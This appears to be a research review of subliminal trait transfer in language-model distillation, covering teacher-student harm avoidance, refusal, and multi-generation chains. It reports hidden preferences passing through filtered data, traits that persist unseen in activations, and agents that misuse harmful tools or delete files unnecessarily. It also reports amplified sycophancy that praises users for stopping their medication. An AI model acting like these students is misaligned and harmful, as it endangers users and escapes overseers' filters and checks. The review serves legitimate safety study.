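In the sycophancy regression, students built on OLMo 3 learned mostly from Qwen and Llama teachers, so the trait apparently passed between model families. But all those students had the same base model, so the regression can't show whether students with a different base model would have inherited as much from the same teachers. Testing this requires training each of several student base models on each of several teachers. *Imprinting*, by Tang and Yen, does this for a model's willingness to accept harm to people.

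### Two teacher families and three students

Tang and Yen trained a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding version of each of two teachers, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They used 22 first-person scenarios, each with two possible endings. In one scenario, a change carries a two percent chance of injury, and the model either holds the change until the risk is gone or treats two percent as low enough to proceed. While training a teacher toward one ending, the researchers pushed its internal activations toward the other, so that the teacher had to learn the habit against resistance.

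Each teacher also had a control version, trained on 22 items about formatting, such as whether to give distances in metres or feet. The controls did not differ significantly from the original model in harm avoidance. This check mattered because in a pilot with a different training format, a control with no safety content had reproduced 59–68% of the intended shift.

The teachers then answered science and reasoning questions step by step. The researchers kept only questions that every version of a teacher had answered correctly, which left 6,943 in the Qwen3 experiments. These answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. Each student trained on one teacher version's answers. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B. Only Granite is unrelated to both teachers, because Qwen2.5 has the same developer and nearly the same vocabulary as Qwen3, and Ministral shares a developer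 with Mistral-Small.

The test, ManagerBench, puts the model in the role of an agent that must choose between its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. For example, faster delivery routes might halve delivery times but bring a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The table shows harm avoidance, the percentage of scenarios in which the model takes the safer option. Each share, calculated for this reference, is the gap in harm avoidance between the students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers, divided by the gap between the teachers.

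| Teacher | Teacher's score | Qwen2.5-7B student | Ministral-8B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | | 35.3 | 14.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3, harm-accepting | 24.9 | 31.0 | 18.9 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3, unmodified | 50.6 | 45.6 | 25.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3, harm-avoiding | 56.3 | 58.7 | 34.2 | 51.5 |
| **Share of the Qwen3 gap** | | **0.88** | **0.48** | **0.75** |
| Mistral, harm-accepting | 21.2 | 30.8 | 10.4 | 30.3 |
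| Mistral, unmodified | 36.8 | 26.6 | 11.3 | 31.0 |
| Mistral, harm-avoiding | 48.0 | 44.3 | 16.4 | 30.7 |
| **Share of the Mistral gap** | | **0.51** | **0.22** | **0.01** |

These shares can be read as slopes only if teachers and students took the same test. Both took the same benchmark, and the main student tests asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the paper doesn't separately specify the teachers' prompt. The prompt makes a large difference. Before distillation, reasoning first instead of answering directly raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm from 17% to 35% and lowered Granite's from 33% to 24%. If the teachers answered directly, the shares would compare two somewhat different traits.

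The largest shares are also partly due to luck. Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen2.5 and Granite students of the two modified Qwen3 teachers with two more random seeds. Averaging over all three seeds lowers the share from 0.88 to 0.74 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.75 to 0.62 for Granite. The students of the harm-avoiding teacher were significantly more cautious with every seed, so the direction of the effect is reliable, though its size remains uncertain.

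The two halves of the Qwen3 range also differ in a way that a single share doesn't show. The harm-avoiding teacher scored only 5.7 points above the unmodified one, but their students differed by 13.2 points (Qwen2.5), 9.1 (Ministral) and 6.9 (Granite). The harm-accepting teacher scored 25.7 points below the unmodified one, and their students differed by 14.6, 6.1 and 16.6 points, in the same order. If we treat the unmodified teacher's students as matched controls, the transfer ratio is above 1 for added caution and between 0.24 and 0.65 for added acceptance of harm. Perhaps training changed the harm-avoiding teacher more than its own score shows.

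Some of the added caution was indiscriminate. In the ManagerBench scenarios where only property is at risk, the sensible choice is to pursue the goal. Qwen2.5 did so 93.5% of the time before distillation and 85.4% after learning from the harm-avoiding Qwen3 teacher. For Granite, the rate fell from 94.7% to 81.7%.

### Refusal did not follow

On two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the students' compliance did not vary consistently with the version of the teacher they were trained on. This is only weak evidence against inherited refusal, because the teacher versions barely differed on these tests and so left the students almost no difference to inherit. The harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher complied with 5.5% of HarmBench requests and 30.7% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 5.0% and 31.4% for the harm-avoiding teacher. The result does show that a student can become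 more willing to risk harm in operational decisions without becoming more willing to help with harmful requests.

Comparing the unmodified teachers is more informative about refusal. Mistral-Small complied with 54.3% of SORRY-Bench requests, 25 points more than Qwen3's 29.1%. The Mistral teacher's students complied 5 points less often than the Qwen3 teacher's students when built on Qwen2.5, 10 points more often when built on Ministral, and about equally often when built on Granite. On average, the Mistral teacher's students complied 2 points more often, for a slope of about 0.07. Refusal may have had little chance to transfer through correct answers to science questions.

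The same comparison gives a different result for harm avoidance. The unmodified teachers differ by 13.7 points, and their students differ by 18.9, 13.7 and 13.7 points, so the slope is at least 1 for all three (to within rounding). But the two teachers differ in many other ways, and the Granite results are a reason to doubt that harm avoidance itself was inherited. Granite students hardly responded to large changes in the Mistral teacher's harm avoidance, yet they reproduced the whole difference between the two teacher families. Something else in Qwen3's answers, such as a more deliberate style of reasoning, probably made students more cautious. A regression across unmodified teachers would have attributed this effect to the teachers' harm avoidance.

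### Teacher, student and pairing

A crossed design separates the effects of teacher and base model. It can also show whether the two interact, meaning that the slope depends on the particular pairing.

Both the base model and the teacher affected how often students avoided harm. Averaged over all six teacher versions, students built on Ministral avoided harm 19% of the time, compared with 36% for Granite and 40% for Qwen2.5. Switching from a harm-accepting to a harm-avoiding teacher raised the students' scores by an average of 14 percentage points over the six pairings, about half of the 29-point gap between the teachers. That share ranged from 0.01 to 0.88 across pairings, so a single slope of 0.5 would summarize the results poorly.

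Granite shows the clearest sign of an interaction. Its share drops from 0.62 with Qwen3 teachers to 0.01 with Mistral, while Qwen2.5's drops only from 0.74 to 0.51. The Qwen3 figures are averages over three seeds. Granite's drop is larger by 0.38, but if the Mistral runs vary between seeds as much as the Qwen3 runs do, the standard error of that difference is about 0.24, so the apparent interaction could be noise.

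The results also give little evidence that traits transfer more between related models. Ministral's share from Mistral-Small, its related teacher, was less than half its share from Qwen3. Over the four pairings of Qwen2.5 and Ministral with the two teacher families, the average share is 0.55 for related pairs and 0.49 for unrelated ones, a difference well within the variation between seeds. No student had the same base model as its teacher, so the experiment can't measure how much a shared base would add.

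A comparison of only two teacher families can't show why the Mistral teachers had less influence on all three students. The families differ in architecture, earlier training and how they acquired the trait. The selected Qwen3 versions had trained for 24 and 30 passes through the scenarios, compared with 10 and 12 for the Mistral versions. In the Pythia experiments of Tang and colleagues, teachers with similar scores produced quite different students depending on how the researchers had implanted the preference.

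Two teacher families and three student models are also too few to show how much the slope varies among model families in general. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the observed value when estimated from two families, and from about 0.5 to 6 times when estimated from three student models. Adding teacher families would reduce this uncertainty more than retraining the same six pairings.

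### What in the answers carries the trait

Tang and Yen looked for the signal in divergence tokens, here the positions where the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would choose different tokens. These tokens made up about 2% of positions, and few of the words were obviously related to safety. For example, "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

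The researchers then left these positions out of training and compared the result with leaving out an equal number of random positions. The gap between the two students was 9.5 points instead of 26.1 for Granite, a reduction of 64%, and 19.6 points instead of 27.1 for Qwen2.5, a reduction of 28%. The reduction for Granite is much larger than the usual variation between seeds, but the one for Qwen2.5 might not be. Accuracy on held-out science questions did not change significantly. The remaining gaps were statistically significant, so masking alone would not have made the choice of teacher irrelevant.

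Paraphrasing the answers didn't remove the trait either. Each of the three original student models rewrote the Qwen3 teachers' answers, and new students trained on the rewritten text. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was still significantly more cautious than the student of the harm-accepting teacher. The gap varied a lot. For Granite students, it was 22 points when Qwen2.5 rewrote the text, 15 when Ministral did and 7 when Granite did. The full ordering did not hold with Granite as the rewriter, because students of the unmodified teacher were the most cautious.

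Students also seem to inherit traits from the rewriter. Ministral had by far the lowest harm avoidance of the three. Compared with the original answers, its paraphrases lowered scores by an average of 27 points for Qwen2.5 students, 13 for Ministral students and 6 for Granite students. Developers who paraphrase data to remove one model's habits may therefore introduce the rewriter's habits.

Another experiment mixed answers from the harm-accepting and unmodified Qwen3 teachers, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% from the unmodified one. Regressing the students' scores on the teachers' average score, weighted by each teacher's share of the answers, gives a slope of 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and 0.69 for Granite. The slopes are similar with only the two unmixed data sets (0.57 and 0.65), so a weighted average appears to be a reasonable parental score for students with two teachers. The relationship was not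 perfectly linear, since Qwen2.5 reached 47% with an even mixture and gained almost nothing beyond that.

### When the teacher only scores

On-policy distillation is difficult with Granite because Granite and Qwen3 split text into tokens differently. Tang and Yen therefore divided each of the student's answers into the smallest pieces that start and end at token boundaries in both models, and compared the two models' probabilities for each piece.

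Averaged over three seeds, harm avoidance was 35.8% for the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.4% for the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-accepting teacher. For Granite, the rates were 42.5% and 33.4%. The gap between students was 0.24 of the gap between teachers for Qwen2.5 and 0.29 for Granite, well under half the fraction the same students inherited from text.

Tang and Yen's result is the opposite of what Askin and colleagues found for harmful advice, where on-policy distillation transferred more than text did. Askin and colleagues' students had the same base model as their teachers, which might make a teacher's scores more effective. But the recipes also differed. Tang and Yen used a learning rate for on-policy distillation a tenth of the rate for text, and they did not tune it. Nobody yet knows which method gives the steeper slope between unrelated models.

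### Safety training after distillation

A developer who discovers an unwanted trait in a student might try to remove it with further training. Tang and Yen trained students of the unmodified and harm-accepting Qwen3 teachers on 5,000 general safety preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows the students' harm avoidance before and after DPO.

| Student | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
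|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6 → 52.1 | 31.0 → 39.3 | 14.6 → 12.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 44.7 → 72.5 | 28.1 → 65.5 | 16.6 → 7.0 |

All four students became more cautious. For Qwen2.5, the improvement came almost entirely from a change in the intercept, since most of the difference between the two teachers' students remained. For Granite, the slope fell by more than half. Preference pairs written specifically about trade-offs between safety and operational goals left similar gaps, of 15.0 and 7.6 points.

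Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 safety responses eliminated most of the difference, but only by making every student worse. Harm avoidance fell below 8% for all four, and each complied with at least 60% of HarmBench requests. With scores so close to the floor, the lack of a gap is weak evidence that the inherited trait is gone.

### Agents trained on filtered records

A habit may matter more in what an agent does with software tools than in how it answers a test. Tang and Yen ran their students on PropensityBench, where the proper tool keeps failing and a harmful one is available. When the harmful tool had an openly harmful name, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher misused tools in 74.7% of the scenarios where it called any tool, compared with 68.1% for the student of the harm-avoiding teacher. But the second student left more scenarios unfinished, and which student has the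 higher misuse rate depends on how those scenarios are counted.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied a more specific habit, deleting things unnecessarily, in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks such as reading files, and a filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "purge". They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, and counted how often its first substantive action was destructive.

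| Student of the Llama-3.1-8B teacher | Before training | After training (average) | Three training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 59.8, 8.8, 37.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 28.0, 21.8, 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 35.4, 3.6, 37.4 |

The average rise of 9.3 points in Qwen is weak evidence of transfer between families. One of the three students became less destructive, and the 95% interval for the average runs from about −38 to 57 points. Qwen also had no matched control student. In Llama, a control student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks rose by 15.2 points, so training on short, direct plans could explain the whole rise in Qwen.

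The evidence for transfer within Llama is stronger. In a stricter control, the student's teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks, but with reversible actions in place of destructive ones. This student scored 6.9%, compared with 35.5% for the biased teacher's student. In a longer test where agents could investigate before acting, the biased teacher's student took a destructive action first 24.9% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the stricter control. Dang and colleagues report no cross-family results for that test.

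Dang and colleagues found a stronger cross-family result for a harmless preference, trying the command "chmod" first to fix file permissions. The Llama teacher did so 95% of the time. Its Qwen student's rate rose from 0% to 45%, while a Llama student with the same base model as the teacher rose only from 5% to 30%. The test had just 20 tasks, and they treat it as a sign that an effect exists, not as a measure of its size. That caution seems wise, because an earlier workshop version of *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reported a deletion rate of 100% against a baseline of 5%, and the current version reports a much lower rate from a test with five times as many tasks.

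The filter may also have passed on information. It removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teacher's plans in the three Llama runs, but at most 3 of 400 from either control teacher. This left plans for only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 original prompts, while the controls kept plans for all 60. The biased and control students therefore trained on different sets of prompts as well as on different teachers' plans, so the controls were no longer fully matched. In 8 of 10 conditions, students tended to be more biased when the filter had removed more of their data, although this pattern was not statistically significant.

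Selection can't be the whole explanation, because transfer also occurred in 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, where the filter kept most of the plans. But selection is a problem for any study that compares a filtered data set with a nearly intact one. A simple remedy is to give the control student only the prompts that remain in the biased teacher's data after filtering, with the same number of examples per prompt.

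### Ordinary text and number sequences

The harm-avoidance results contrast with earlier findings that number sequences usually fail to transfer a preference between different base models. Ordinary text can transfer a preference more easily, perhaps because it retains faint associations that many models have learned. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* found no clear drop in transfer to students from other families, although commenters questioned whether this is the same phenomenon as learning from numbers.

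The division between text and numbers has exceptions. Tang and colleagues found that number sequences carried preferences for trees and colors between different small models, and the transfer was statistically significant when they pooled six such preferences. Dong and colleagues also detected preferences across model families, but their results were noisier because the data reflected many other differences between the families. Finding the effect required matched control students.

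Blank and colleagues' work on steering vectors offers a reason why the pairing of teacher and student matters. They extracted a vector for each of ten traits from Qwen2.5-7B and from OLMo-3-7B, and tested whether adding it to a model made text from a teacher with that trait easier to predict. It helped most reliably when the vector and the text came from the same model. If part of the signal is specific to one model and part is common to many, unrelated students should inherit only the common part, and the slope should depend on how large that part is for a given trait and kind of text.

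A student can pick up its teacher's style even when the two have different base models. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compared students of three teachers on the same base models and found that each teacher's characteristic sentence patterns reappeared mainly in its own students. A judge could therefore mistake style for a trait even when the teacher and student are unrelated models.

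## Chains of distillation over several generations

A student can become a teacher in turn, sometimes by accident, because models write some of the web text on which later models train. A slope measured over one round of training would be much more useful if it also predicted the outcome of such a chain. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still described the survival of traits over repeated distillation as a question worth investigating.

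### Repeating a one-step slope

Suppose every student in a chain has the same slope b on its teacher, and the intercept is zero. If the first teacher scores T₀, its student scores bT₀, the next student b²T₀, and the model after n generations

Tₙ = bⁿT₀.

With a slope of 0.5, about a thousandth of the trait would remain after ten generations.

If each student is a fresh copy of a base model with score B, and the intercept reflects only the pull of that base model, the distance from B shrinks instead:

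Tₙ − B = bⁿ(T₀ − B).

In the earlier example with S = 12 + 0.4T, the base model scored 20%, and chains starting from either teacher would approach that score. A chain that began with the 40% teacher would go to 28%, 23.2% and 21.3% over three generations, and one that began with the 10% teacher would go to 16%, 18.4% and 19.4%.

Research on cultural evolution has a similar result. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a proof by Griffiths and Kalish that if each learner in a chain applies Bayes' rule to data from the previous learner, the learners' beliefs converge to the prior. The prior is what a learner expects before seeing any data. In distillation, the base model takes the place of the prior.

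Both formulas assume that b never changes. Economists have often made the same assumption about income, using the slope of children's income on their parents' to predict the income of more distant descendants. Stuhler calls this a statistical fallacy in *Mobility Across Multiple Generations* and concludes that family advantages probably last longer than this method predicts, possibly much longer. One cause he considers is luck. If part of a parent's income is luck that doesn't pass to the children, the slope between parent and child is lower, and raising that slope to the tenth power to predict ten generations ahead counts the same loss ten times.

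Differences between chains also make the average slope underestimate how much of a trait remains. Suppose half of all chains have a slope of 0.9 and half have a slope of 0.1. The average slope is 0.5, which predicts that 0.1% of the trait will remain after ten generations. But the first half would keep 35% and the second half almost nothing, for an average of 17%.

The slope can also change within a chain, because every model in the middle is first a student and then a teacher. Tang and colleagues compared versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining and found that the ability to pass on a preference develops separately from the ability to acquire one, and that some versions were better teachers but worse students.

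### Ten generations of owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues ran three chains of ten generations. To make the original teachers, they fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer named owls. Each teacher continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only replies made of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining replies, which contained no text about owls, and then wrote the numbers for the next student.

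The researchers measured the trait in two ways. First, they asked each model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that contained "owl", "owls" or "owlet". Second, they looked at the model's activations on the same questions and calculated

internal score = v · (h_model − h_base),

where h is the list of activations at the end of the question. The vector v has length 1 and points in the direction in which owl training had moved the teachers away from the original model. For each chain, v came from the other two chains' teachers, so it didn't depend on quirks of the teacher under study.

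The table gives averages over the three chains, with the internal score as a percentage of the original teacher's. The last column shows what would remain if every step had lost as much as the first.

| | Original teacher | First student | Tenth student | Tenth student, if b were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% | 0.3% |
| Internal score | 100% | 75% | 57.5% | 5% |

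The original model named owls in none of 300 answers, so the pull of the base model can't explain why so much of the trait remained. The simple formula bⁿT₀ should apply, but it predicts an owl count about 75 times too low.

Two other chains served as controls. One began with an unmodified copy of the model and ran for two generations, and its internal scores were close to zero. The other began with a teacher with a preference for owls, but this teacher answered most of the number requests with text, so only 444 of its 30,000 replies passed the filter. Its first student named owls in 2 of 60 answers, about the same rate as the original model on the same questions (6 of 240). When the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to 444 replies, the rate among its students fell from 36.7% to 3.9%, so a shortage of data is enough to explain why the second chain failed.

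### Why the later losses were smaller

After the first step, each generation named owls about 90% as often as the one before. The most likely reason for this change in rate is that the original teachers had learned from text about owls, while every later teacher had learned from numbers. Numbers may carry only part of what the owl text taught, and a student that learned that part from numbers may be able to pass most of it on in the same way.

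For example, suppose 62 of the original teacher's 100 points could pass through numbers, and each step kept 90% of them. The first student would score 56% and the tenth 22%, close to the real results. This match isn't independent evidence, since two assumed values can always be chosen to fit two results. But the example shows how a one-time loss, like the loss of a parent's luck, can make the first drop a poor guide to later ones. The first drop in the internal score is also partly an artifact, because v comes from teachers, which biases the score toward them over any student.

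Vo and colleagues selected two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their replies passed the filter. Eight teachers trained in the same way, apart from the random seed, all named owls every time on an initial check, but between 1.5% and 96.5% of their replies passed, and the filter removed nearly all the replies from two of them. A teacher picked at random might therefore fail to pass on the trait at all in the first step, and researchers could not predict this from its own owl score.

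Selection probably doesn't explain the slow decay afterward. The chain whose seed the researchers had fixed in advance kept 90% of its owl rate per step, compared with 88% and 92% in the two selected chains.

Even in the later generations, the average share kept per step rose from 86% between the first and fifth students to 93% between the fifth and tenth. If it had stayed at 86%, the tenth student would have named owls 14% of the time instead of 21%.

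It is unclear whether the trait would eventually disappear. A curve that levels off fits the owl counts slightly better than one that declines to zero, but it levels off at 23%, above the final score of 21.1%. The internal score declined more smoothly. A power law fitted to the first seven students predicted the next three to within 0.2 percentage points, and if it continued to hold, the hundredth student would still have 45% of the teacher's score. Ten generations are too few to be very confident in that figure.

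All three original teachers scored 100%, so the experiment can't show whether a weaker preference would decay at the same rate. Researchers could test this by starting more chains from teachers at 30% and 60% and regressing the tenth students' scores on the original teachers' scores.

### A trait that doesn't appear in the answers

These tests used Qwen's default system prompt, which was also present throughout training. When Vo and colleagues replaced it with an empty one, the tenth students never named owls in 180 answers. Their internal scores remained positive on every question, at about 27% of their teachers'. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, they named owls in 3 of 180 answers.

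With the empty prompt, the original teachers still named owls in 80% of answers, so the test could detect the preference. The first students named owls in only 2 of 180 answers. For the same models, dividing the students' rate by the teachers' gives a slope of 0.56 with the default prompt and 0.01 with the empty one. Nief and colleagues found a similar dependence on the prompt in a student that preferred wolves.

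The first students barely showed the trait when tested with an empty prompt, but they passed it on, and nine generations later it was still easy to detect with the default prompt. A low behavioral score in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of the trait in a model's future students. A study should at least test each model with the prompt used in its training and report a separate slope for each setting.

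The internal score has weaknesses too. In the failed chain, students tested with the default prompt had internal scores of 15–18% of their teacher's, even though they had not acquired the habit. Calculating the score also requires the original teachers, so it can't reveal a trait that nobody suspects.

Stronger evidence comes from adding the difference between a tenth student and the original model to the original model's activations. This made the original model name owls in 18.9% of answers with the empty prompt and 21.1% with the default prompt. Differences computed from students in the two control chains produced no owls. The tenth students had evidently kept something specific to owls, even in the setting where they never named owls. However, the added vector was nearly as large as the activations, so it is unclear whether ordinary use would bring the preference out.

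### Checking the owl count

A model can mention an owl without preferring owls, so the researchers had people and language models check 340 answers without seeing where each answer came from or whether the keyword search had flagged it. The sample consisted of all 205 flagged answers and 135 unflagged ones. One human annotator agreed with the search on all 340, and the majority vote of seven language models from outside the Qwen family agreed with it on 339.

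Only 15 of these answers came from tenth-generation students with an empty system prompt. None expressed a preference for owls, but with so few checks, the 95% upper limit on the share of preferences the keyword search missed is 20.4%. The true share is probably much lower, because a missed answer would have to choose owls without using the word. The exact rates are less certain than the audit alone suggests, because in a separate comparison of 720 answers, a language-model judge agreed with the keyword search on 83% to 98%, depending on the model tested.

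### Traits that fade, persist or grow

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and a mystical manner they call bliss. They trained a first model on examples of a trait, had it answer requests for advice, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and then repeated the process. Unlike lists of numbers, these answers could display the trait openly. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of each trait from 1 to 100, based on only 12 questions per trait.

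Most traits faded or held steady. Larger data sets preserved them better, and with enough examples the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 rounds. A score that stays well above the original model's for that long implies a slope close to 1, so slow decay is not limited to owls and numbers.

A few traits grew stronger. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above the first model's in the fourth round or later. In a version of the experiment with free-form documents, this happened in 12 of 270 runs. Amplification was hard to reproduce. When the researchers repeated amplifying runs of the advice experiment from the same first model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified again. When they retrained the first model too, only 1 of 170 did.

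Amplified models usually became incoherent. One superstitious model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. Sycophancy was more worrying because some amplified models still wrote fluently while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication. But only 5 of 40 repeats from the same first model reproduced this growth in sycophancy, and none of 40 did after retraining.

Preference training gave a different result. In each round, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Training continued from the latest model's weights. Optimism and bliss rose over successive rounds under a wide range of settings, misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose. Starting each round from the original model's weights mostly prevented these increases.

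A fresh copy starts every round at the same B, which pulls the score back toward B. If the student instead starts as a copy of its teacher, B equals the teacher's score T, and this pull disappears. If each round then adds δ points, the score after n rounds is T₀ + nδ, where T₀ is the first teacher's score, until it reaches the top of the scale. Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they continued from the same weights with document training, so continuing from the same weights is not enough by itself to amplify a trait.

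In a summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, the team calls restarting from the original model the cleanest defense but probably an unrealistic one, because developers want improvements to accumulate. The summary also lists sycophancy among the traits that preference training amplifies, but the paper describes preference experiments on only the other four traits named above.

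Existing biases can behave differently from implanted traits. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on biographies it had generated and measured the gap in how well it recognized men's and women's occupations. In one chain that kept its weights between rounds, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. In another, which used different prompts to generate the biographies, it peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then returned to 13.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 42% to 32% in the first chain and to 25%, the level expected from guessing, in the second.

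A model can become more biased each round even if the slope is only 0.5, as long as it starts below the level toward which training pulls it. A rising score therefore doesn't show that the slope is above 1. Measuring the slope would require a second chain that starts with a different amount of bias. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to this design. It compares the political lean of the last generation with that of the human text at the start of the chain, using a fresh base model in every generation. The final lean differed slightly between base models, with Falcon3-1B chains ending somewhat further left than the others.

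### Thresholds and refusal

Some of Roe and colleagues' results suggest a threshold. For hopelessness, the first model scored about 5% with 14 training examples, 40% with 16, and over 80% with 18. When the response is this steep, a small difference between two models could grow or vanish in their students, depending on where the models started.

Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, propose a theory of refusal with this property. Let r be the share of ordinary requests a model answers and h the share of harmful requests it refuses. Its ability to tell them apart is

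K = ln[r/(1 − r)] + ln[h/(1 − h)].

A model that treats both kinds of request alike has K = 0. In the simplest case, where students start with no overall leaning toward answering or refusing, the change in K per generation is approximately

4γ tanh(K/4) − λK.

Here γ is the strength of the teacher's influence, and λ is the fraction of K lost because each student is smaller than its teacher. When K is small, it changes by about (γ − λ)K in each generation, so the one-step slope is 1 + γ − λ. If γ is smaller than λ, K shrinks toward zero over the generations. If γ is twice λ, any chain with a positive K settles at about 7.7, which means answering 98% of ordinary requests and refusing 98% of harmful ones.

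When students start with a strong tendency to answer everything or refuse everything, the theory allows a third outcome, in which K survives only if the first teacher's K exceeds a threshold. Two teachers whose K values fall on either side of that threshold could have similar students at first but completely different descendants ten generations later.

Du and colleagues checked the formula for K against published data on one model's refusals, but they did not test their predictions about chains. Their theory also assumes that a student's K before distillation is a fixed fraction of its teacher's, whereas Vo and colleagues restarted every student from the same model. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reliability--Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026), covers that case and finds that K can decay, hold steady or grow, depending on the student's starting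 point and how strongly the teacher influences it. Running chains from teachers with different refusal rates would test both versions of the theory.

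## Comparisons of released teachers and students

Developers have released models that learned from other models, and outsiders can compare some of these students with their teachers. Nobody arranged the differences between the teachers, and the students come from real development pipelines, with the filters and recipes their developers chose. The training sets can also be much larger than those in most experiments. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to train six students of its reasoning model R1.

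Outside researchers usually can't see the training data or compare the student with a matched control. The developer may have trained the student further after distillation, which could obscure the teacher's influence or be mistaken for it. Few teacher-student pairs are well documented, and several often share the same teacher.

### A coding agent and its teacher

SWE-agent-LM-32B, the student of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, started as Qwen2.5-32B. *Agent trajectories as programs* compares 284 of the teacher's runs with 498 of the student's on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It treats each run as a sequence of actions, such as reading a file or running a test, and measures how far apart two agents' habits are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

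JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q).

Here p and q are the shares of each action in the two agents' runs, and H is entropy, which is higher when an agent spreads its choices more evenly. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the agents have no actions in common.

The student's divergence from its teacher was 0.25. Different generations of the same model family diverged by 0.52, and the same model diverged by 0.53 when run in two different scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools). Teacher and student both ran in the scaffold SWE-agent, which would make them more alike. But the other Claude generations also ran in it, so the shared scaffold probably doesn't fully explain the low divergence between teacher and student.

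The teacher and student also had the same most distinctive habit, running a test straight after creating a file. This is some evidence of inheritance, but two agents can evidently have similar habits without one learning from the other. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also shared their most distinctive habit, editing a file straight after creating it, and the study doesn't list either as the other's student.

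The student's entropy was 0.41 bits lower than the teacher's, roughly equivalent to choosing among a quarter fewer equally common actions. The student relied more heavily on part of the teacher's repertoire. At the finer level of tool signatures, its successful runs shared 20.4% with the teacher and its failed runs shared 19.3%. The paper suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could help a student succeed, but a gap of 1.1 percentage points is weak support. The gap may also arise because easy problems lead any agent through the same standard steps.

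The comparison lacks a measurement of Qwen2.5-32B before it trained on Claude's records. If its divergence from Claude was 0.50 then, training halved it, but if it was already 0.30, training changed little. Even with that measurement, one teacher-student pair isn't enough to estimate a slope. Training a second copy of Qwen2.5-32B on another agent's records would at least show whether each student is closer to its own teacher than to the other.

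### R1, Llama-3.3-70B and their common descendant

Researchers can compare DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with both its teacher, R1, and the model it was before distillation, Llama-3.3-70B, because both are public. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave all three models the same English-language safety tests in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. One test, AirBench, has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. Two smaller tests have fewer prompts: one has 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the other has 500 requests to misuse a tool that runs code. GPT-4o judged a response safe if it gave no help with the harmful request.

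Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom tested R1 in Chinese for *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), then tested the students and their presumed base models for *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). Both papers used CHiSafetyBench, which has multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content and open questions that a model should decline. The published percentages fit a test with 1,567 multiple-choice questions and 463 open ones.

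The table gives each model's score in percent. The share of the gap is (S − B)/(T − B), where S, B and T are the scores of the student, its base model and the teacher. The rough 95% intervals treat all answers as independent.

| Measure | Base (B) | Student (S) | Teacher (T) | Share of gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, AirBench | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | Below both | |
| Safe responses, cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 0.24 | −0.03 to 0.52 |
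| Safe responses, code tool | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 1.31 | 0.96 to 1.66 |
| Refusals, Chinese | 52.5 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 0.17 | −0.22 to 0.56 |
| Responsible replies, Chinese | 50.3 | 53.8 | 67.2 | 0.21 | −0.14 to 0.55 |
| Harmful replies, Chinese | 6.9 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
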